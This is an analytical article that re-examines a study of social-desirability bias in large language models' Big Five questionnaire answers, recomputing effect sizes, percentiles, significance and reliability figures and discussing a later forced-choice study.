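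The researchers scored the choices with a statistical model instead of counting them, because in a count every point for one trait is a point lost for another, and all respondents end up with the same total. In the model, each statement has a strength for each respondent, which depends on the respondent's level of the trait and on how closely the statement reflects that trait. The difference in strength between the two statements predicts the choice. Fitting the model to all the answers gives trait scores that researchers can compare between respondents.

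They then tested three versions each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Each model played 50 invented people with known Big Five profiles, answering once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. It did this both with the pairs and with the same 60 statements rated one by one.

With ordinary ratings, the instruction to impress moved all five traits in the desirable direction in every model. With paired statements, the overall shift was smaller in all nine models and often close to zero, though some models still shifted noticeably. The 2026 study doesn't show that paired statements would remove the batch-size effect, because it did not vary the number of items per prompt and its researchers asked for the shifts, whereas those Salecha and colleagues measured appeared without any such request.

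The study checked whether the paired format still measured anything, which the 2024 coding experiment could not do. The researchers had written the profiles, so they could correlate them with the scores under honest instructions. The correlations were generally lower with pairs than with ordinary ratings, but most were at least 0.5, which the researchers consider acceptable. Some of the drop may come from having less data, since 60 statements give 60 ratings but only 30 choices.

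## Turning answers into human standard deviations

GPT-4's average shift of 0.82 points is hard to judge on its own. If nearly everyone scored between 3 and 4 on a trait, a shift that size would carry a person past most of the population, but it would mean much less if people's scores spread evenly from 1 to 5. Salecha and colleagues therefore divided each shift by the trait's standard deviation (SD) among people, which measures how widely people's scores spread around the average:

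shift in human SDs = (score at the larger batch size − score at one item) / human SD

### GPT-4's five traits

GPT-4 scored 3.25 on conscientiousness with one item per prompt and 4.20 with twenty. The manuscript reports the difference as 0.96 points rather than 0.95, presumably because the authors subtracted before rounding. It converts this difference to 1.42 human SDs, so the human SD must be about 0.68 points (0.96 / 1.42).

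Neuroticism fell by 0.85 points, from 2.87 to 2.02. The paper gives this drop as 1.10 SDs, which implies a human SD of about 0.77 points. Extraversion rose by 0.89 SDs, and openness and agreeableness rose by about 1.3 SDs on average. Averaging the size of the change across all five traits gives the 1.20 SDs that Salecha and coauthors report in their abstract.

The implied human SDs range from about 0.55 to 0.82 points, depending on the trait. A half-point shift therefore equals about 0.9 SDs on the trait where people differ least and about 0.6 SDs on the trait where they differ most.

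The manuscript's text gives the rise in the four desirable traits as about 0.75 points, which looks slightly too low. They must have risen by about 0.81 for the five-trait average to be 0.82. The accompanying figure of 1.22 SDs does fit the five-trait average of 1.20 SDs.

### Movement is not distance from the average person

The formula doesn't include the human average, so a shift of 1.42 SDs means that GPT-4's score moved that far from its single-item score, whatever that score was.

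Finding out where GPT-4 stands among people requires human means as well. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* supplies a set, rescaled to run from 1 to 5. They come from Srivastava, John and colleagues (2003), in *Development of Personality in Early and Middle Adulthood*, who analysed the answers of 132,515 adults aged 21 to 60 to an online Big Five questionnaire. With these norms, two of GPT-4's traits look like this:

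| Trait | Human mean (SD) | GPT-4, one item | GPT-4, twenty items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 3.55 (0.73) | 3.25: 0.41 SDs below the mean | 4.20: 0.89 SDs above |
| Neuroticism | 3.04 (0.88) | 2.87: 0.19 SDs below the mean | 2.02: 1.16 SDs below |

GPT-4 started below the human average on conscientiousness, so nearly a third of its shift only brought it up to that average. On openness, it ended just 0.2 SDs above the human mean of 3.98. A shift of more than one SD therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4's answers showed far more openness than most people's.

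A model can also score far from the human mean with no shift between batch sizes. GPT-5's conscientiousness score of 4.69 in the personality-steering study is 1.56 SDs above the same human mean, but its shift would be zero if it gave those answers at every batch size.

These distances are rough because the human norms come from the Big Five Inventory and GPT-4's scores come from the 100-item questionnaire. If one questionnaire has statements that are easier to agree with, everyone's average scores on it will be higher. The shifts are more reliable because both scores come from the same items and only the SD comes from elsewhere. Replacing the study's SDs with those of Srivastava and colleagues lowers GPT-4's average shift from 1.20 to about 1.07 SDs, which is still large.

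### Where the human SDs came from

Salecha and coauthors credit their norms to Hughes, Costello and colleagues (2021). *The Big Five Across Socioeconomic Status* examines how personality relates to education, income and occupation, and it uses the Big Five Inventory. Salecha and coauthors therefore measured GPT-4's shift with one questionnaire but expressed it in standard deviations from another, and the two questionnaires differ in ways that affect the size of an SD.

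The choice of human sample affects the result, because a more varied group has larger SDs, which make a model's shift look smaller. Hughes and colleagues used data from AIID, a large online study whose volunteers came to a research website between 2004 and 2007. These volunteers may well differ from the general population in education and income. But Hughes and colleagues found that personality and socioeconomic status were largely independent, with most correlations below 0.1, so an unusual mix of incomes or degrees should not distort the norms much.

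A difference in response scales could cause a larger error. *Hidden Invalidity Among 15 Commonly Used Measures in Social and Personality Psychology* analysed 144,496 sessions from the same online study. Participants answered every questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 6, including the Big Five Inventory, which normally uses 1 to 5. A six-point scale has five steps between its ends and a five-point scale has four, so converting an SD to the five-point scale means multiplying it by 4/5, which turns 0.85 into 0.68. Without this conversion, GPT-4's conscientiousness shift would come out as 1.13 SDs instead of about 1.4.

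The manuscript's main text does not describe a conversion, but someone seems to have made one. The implied SDs for conscientiousness and neuroticism, 0.68 and 0.77, are a little below the 0.73 and 0.88 of Srivastava and colleagues. If they were unconverted six-point values, the converted SDs would be about 0.54 and 0.62, which seems too low for the same questionnaire. If Salecha and colleagues did forget the conversion, they understated their result, and GPT-4's average shift would be 1.50 SDs.

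The number of items also affects the SD, because a trait score is an average over items, and averaging over more of them removes more of the random variation in people's answers. The Big Five Inventory has 8 to 10 items per trait, and the 100-item questionnaire would have 20 if divided evenly. If all items vary equally and any two items for the same trait correlate at 0.3, the SD of a 20-item score is about 6% smaller than that of a 9-item score, which would raise GPT-4's 1.20 to roughly 1.27.

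The choice of norms can plausibly move the headline figure of 1.20 by about a tenth, and a scale error could move it by a quarter, so the second decimal place means very little. The shift in points doesn't depend on any of this, so it is better for comparing models.

### All eight models, from one item to ten

For the comparison between models, Salecha and colleagues used batches of one and ten items. They averaged the absolute size of the shift over the five traits:

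| Model | Average shift in points | In human SDs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

In the abstract, Salecha and coauthors list GPT-4's 1.20 SDs alongside Llama 3's 0.98. GPT-4's figure is the change from one item to twenty, while Llama 3's is the change from one to ten. At ten items, GPT-4's figure is 1.06, so the two models are nearly tied, with a gap of 0.08 SDs rather than 0.22.

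Salecha and colleagues also conclude that larger and more recent models show more bias. This holds within each company's models, but few comparisons support it. The two Llama models both have 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), so the jump from 0.12 to 0.67 points must come from something other than size that Meta changed between the generations. The two Claude models belong to the same generation, so comparing them can show an effect of size but not of recency. OpenAI's three models differ in both size and recency, and Google has only one model in the table.

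The pattern is weaker across companies. Claude 3 Haiku, released in 2024, shifted less than text-davinci-002, a much older model from the GPT-3 series. Claude 3 Opus is also newer than the tested version of GPT-4 but shifted a little over half as much.

### The "90th percentile"

Salecha told Stanford HAI that GPT-4's change was like talking to an average person who, after five questions, is "suddenly in the 90th percentile for extroversion".

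If trait scores follow a normal distribution, a move of 0.89 SDs up from the average reaches about the 81st percentile. Reaching the 90th takes 1.28 SDs. The 0.89 figure is for batches of twenty items. The manuscript's figure shows GPT-4's scores moving further as the batch grows, so the percentile for batches of five would presumably be lower.

GPT-4 did not start exactly at the average either. Its single-item extraversion score of 3.00 is 0.2 SDs below the mean in the norms of Srivastava and colleagues, and from there it would end near the 75th percentile after twenty items. The remark fits the overall result better than it fits extraversion, because the overall shift of 1.20 SDs would lead from the average to the 88th percentile.

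In the same interview, Eichstaedt called the effect size "insane" and said that you never see this in humans. The effect is large by the usual standards of psychology, but nobody has a comparable human figure, because a person can't answer a hundred items with no memory of the previous ones.

### What thirty trials can establish

Salecha and coauthors report 95% confidence intervals for the 30 trials and mark GPT-4's shifts as significant at p < 0.001. Since the trials all come from the same model, these figures indicate how consistently the result would recur if the researchers ran that model again with the same prompts.

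Repeat runs of one model differ much less than people do. In the personality-steering study, the SDs across 20 runs were between 0.11 and 0.39 points, against 0.66 to 0.90 among people. Suppose GPT-4's runs had an SD of 0.25. The average of 30 runs would then have a standard error of

0.25 / √30 ≈ 0.046

and a 95% interval of about 0.09 points either way. The standard error of a difference between two such averages is about 0.065. A shift of 0.82 is more than twelve times as large, and a shift of only 0.22 would already reach p < 0.001.

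The tiny p-value therefore rules out random variation between runs, which was never very likely to explain a shift this large. More trials would make the p-value smaller, but we would learn nothing from them about other prompts, questionnaires or models.

Random variation could matter more for Llama 2. The eight-model table averages absolute differences, so random rises and falls on different traits add up instead of canceling. With the same assumed SD of 0.25, a model with no real shift would still show an average difference of about 0.05 points. Llama 2's average of 0.12 is larger, but still small enough that the direction of each trait's shift matters more than the average.

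All eight models showed the effect, which is better evidence that it is general. If each model were equally likely to shift in either direction, the chance of all eight shifting in the desirable direction would be 1 in 256. This assumes the models are independent, which is generous because their developers trained them on overlapping text and tuned them for similar purposes.

### Consistency across five different traits

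Salecha and colleagues found the answers consistent both within each trait (Cronbach's alpha above 0.8) and across all 100 items (above 0.93). In its standardised form, alpha depends only on the number of items *k* and their average correlation *r*:

alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For a 20-item trait, an alpha of 0.8 requires an average correlation of about 0.17, against the 0.12 needed for 0.93 with 100 items.

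The second figure, an alpha of 0.93 for the whole questionnaire, is oddly high. The Big Five are supposed to be mostly independent, so we should learn little about a person's answer to an item about parties from their answer to one about chores. If items from different traits did not correlate at all and each trait had an alpha of 0.8, the alpha for the whole questionnaire would be only about 0.77. An alpha of 0.93 requires items from different traits to correlate at about 0.10, more than half as strongly as items from the same trait.

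The reported alphas are minimums, so the traits could be fully independent if each had an alpha of about 0.97. If the alphas are much lower than that, answers about different traits must be related.

A general tendency to give flattering answers could produce this result, if the researchers reverse-scored neuroticism for this calculation. People show a similar tendency. Schimmack, a psychologist who has reanalysed Big Five data on his blog, treats evaluative bias as a separate factor that affects people's answers on all five scales.

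High consistency is therefore weak evidence that the questionnaire measures five traits in a model, or even in people. In *Hidden Invalidity*, 88% of 26 widely used scales looked good on internal consistency alone, but only 4% passed when the researchers also tested whether scores were stable over time, whether items grouped as expected, and whether the scale worked the same way across ages and genders. Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026), in *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, set a similar standard for simulated respondents, whose scores must be plausible and whose answers must also vary as people's do and show the same relations between traits.

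The manuscript also gives a split-half reliability of 0.79. To calculate this, researchers divide a questionnaire into two halves, score each half and correlate the scores. A half is less reliable than the whole because it has fewer items, so they apply the Spearman-Brown correction, 2*r* / (1 + *r*). A corrected value of 0.79 means the halves correlated at about 0.65. The 0.79 is close to the minimum alpha for single traits and well below the 0.93 for all items, so it probably describes the trait scales.

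The main text doesn't specify which runs went into these figures, and their interpretation depends on that. Alpha can be high only if respondents differ. If Salecha and coauthors combined runs from different batch sizes, the shift itself would create those differences, because the twenty-item runs would score more favourably than the single-item runs on all five traits. The high alpha would then be another result of the bias. Calculating alpha for the single-item runs alone would show how much consistency remains without the shift.
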